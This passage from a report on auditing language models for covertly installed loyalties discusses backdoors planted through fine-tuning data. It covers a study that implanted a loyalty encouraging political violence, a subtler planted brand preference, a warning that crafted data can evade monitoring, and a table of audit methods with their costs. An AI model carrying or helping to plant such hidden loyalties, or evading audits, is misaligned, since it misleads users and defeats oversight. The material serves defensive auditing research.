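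The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger installed encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise. But a conversation in which an assistant recommends airline A looks normal, so an auditor would have to count recommendations across the dataset instead of reading conversations one at a time. Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker may craft data that evades this kind of monitoring.

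### What each response costs

| Response | Work for the auditor | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Several comparisons | Fitting a lens once for each base model, then running thousands of short texts through both models | Both sets of weights |
| Matched control | Repeating the training, preferably several times | The true recipe and the training data |
| Activation-matched reference | One short fine-tune for each suspect | The suspect's weights |
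| High-temperature sampling | About 10,000 answers at each setting in the test by Pallakonda and colleagues | The weights, or control over the temperature |
| Diffing agent | 50 investigations of up to ten rounds each in Google DeepMind's tests | The ability to question both models |
| Secured base model | Checking hashes and examining each stage | Stored checkpoints, at about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion weights |
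| Separate updates | A separate audit for each update | Extra training runs, and possibly a weaker model |

The storage figure, which assumes two bytes per weight, is small compared with the cost of training such a model. Most of the auditor's other costs are modest too, but the cost of the matched control depends heavily on the model's size. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at most about two GPU-hours to train each of their controls, on models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Repeating months of training on a leading company's model would cost about as much as the original training. Submitting updates separately would make controls more affordable, because the auditor could repeat one small update at a time and choose the updates that looked most suspicious.
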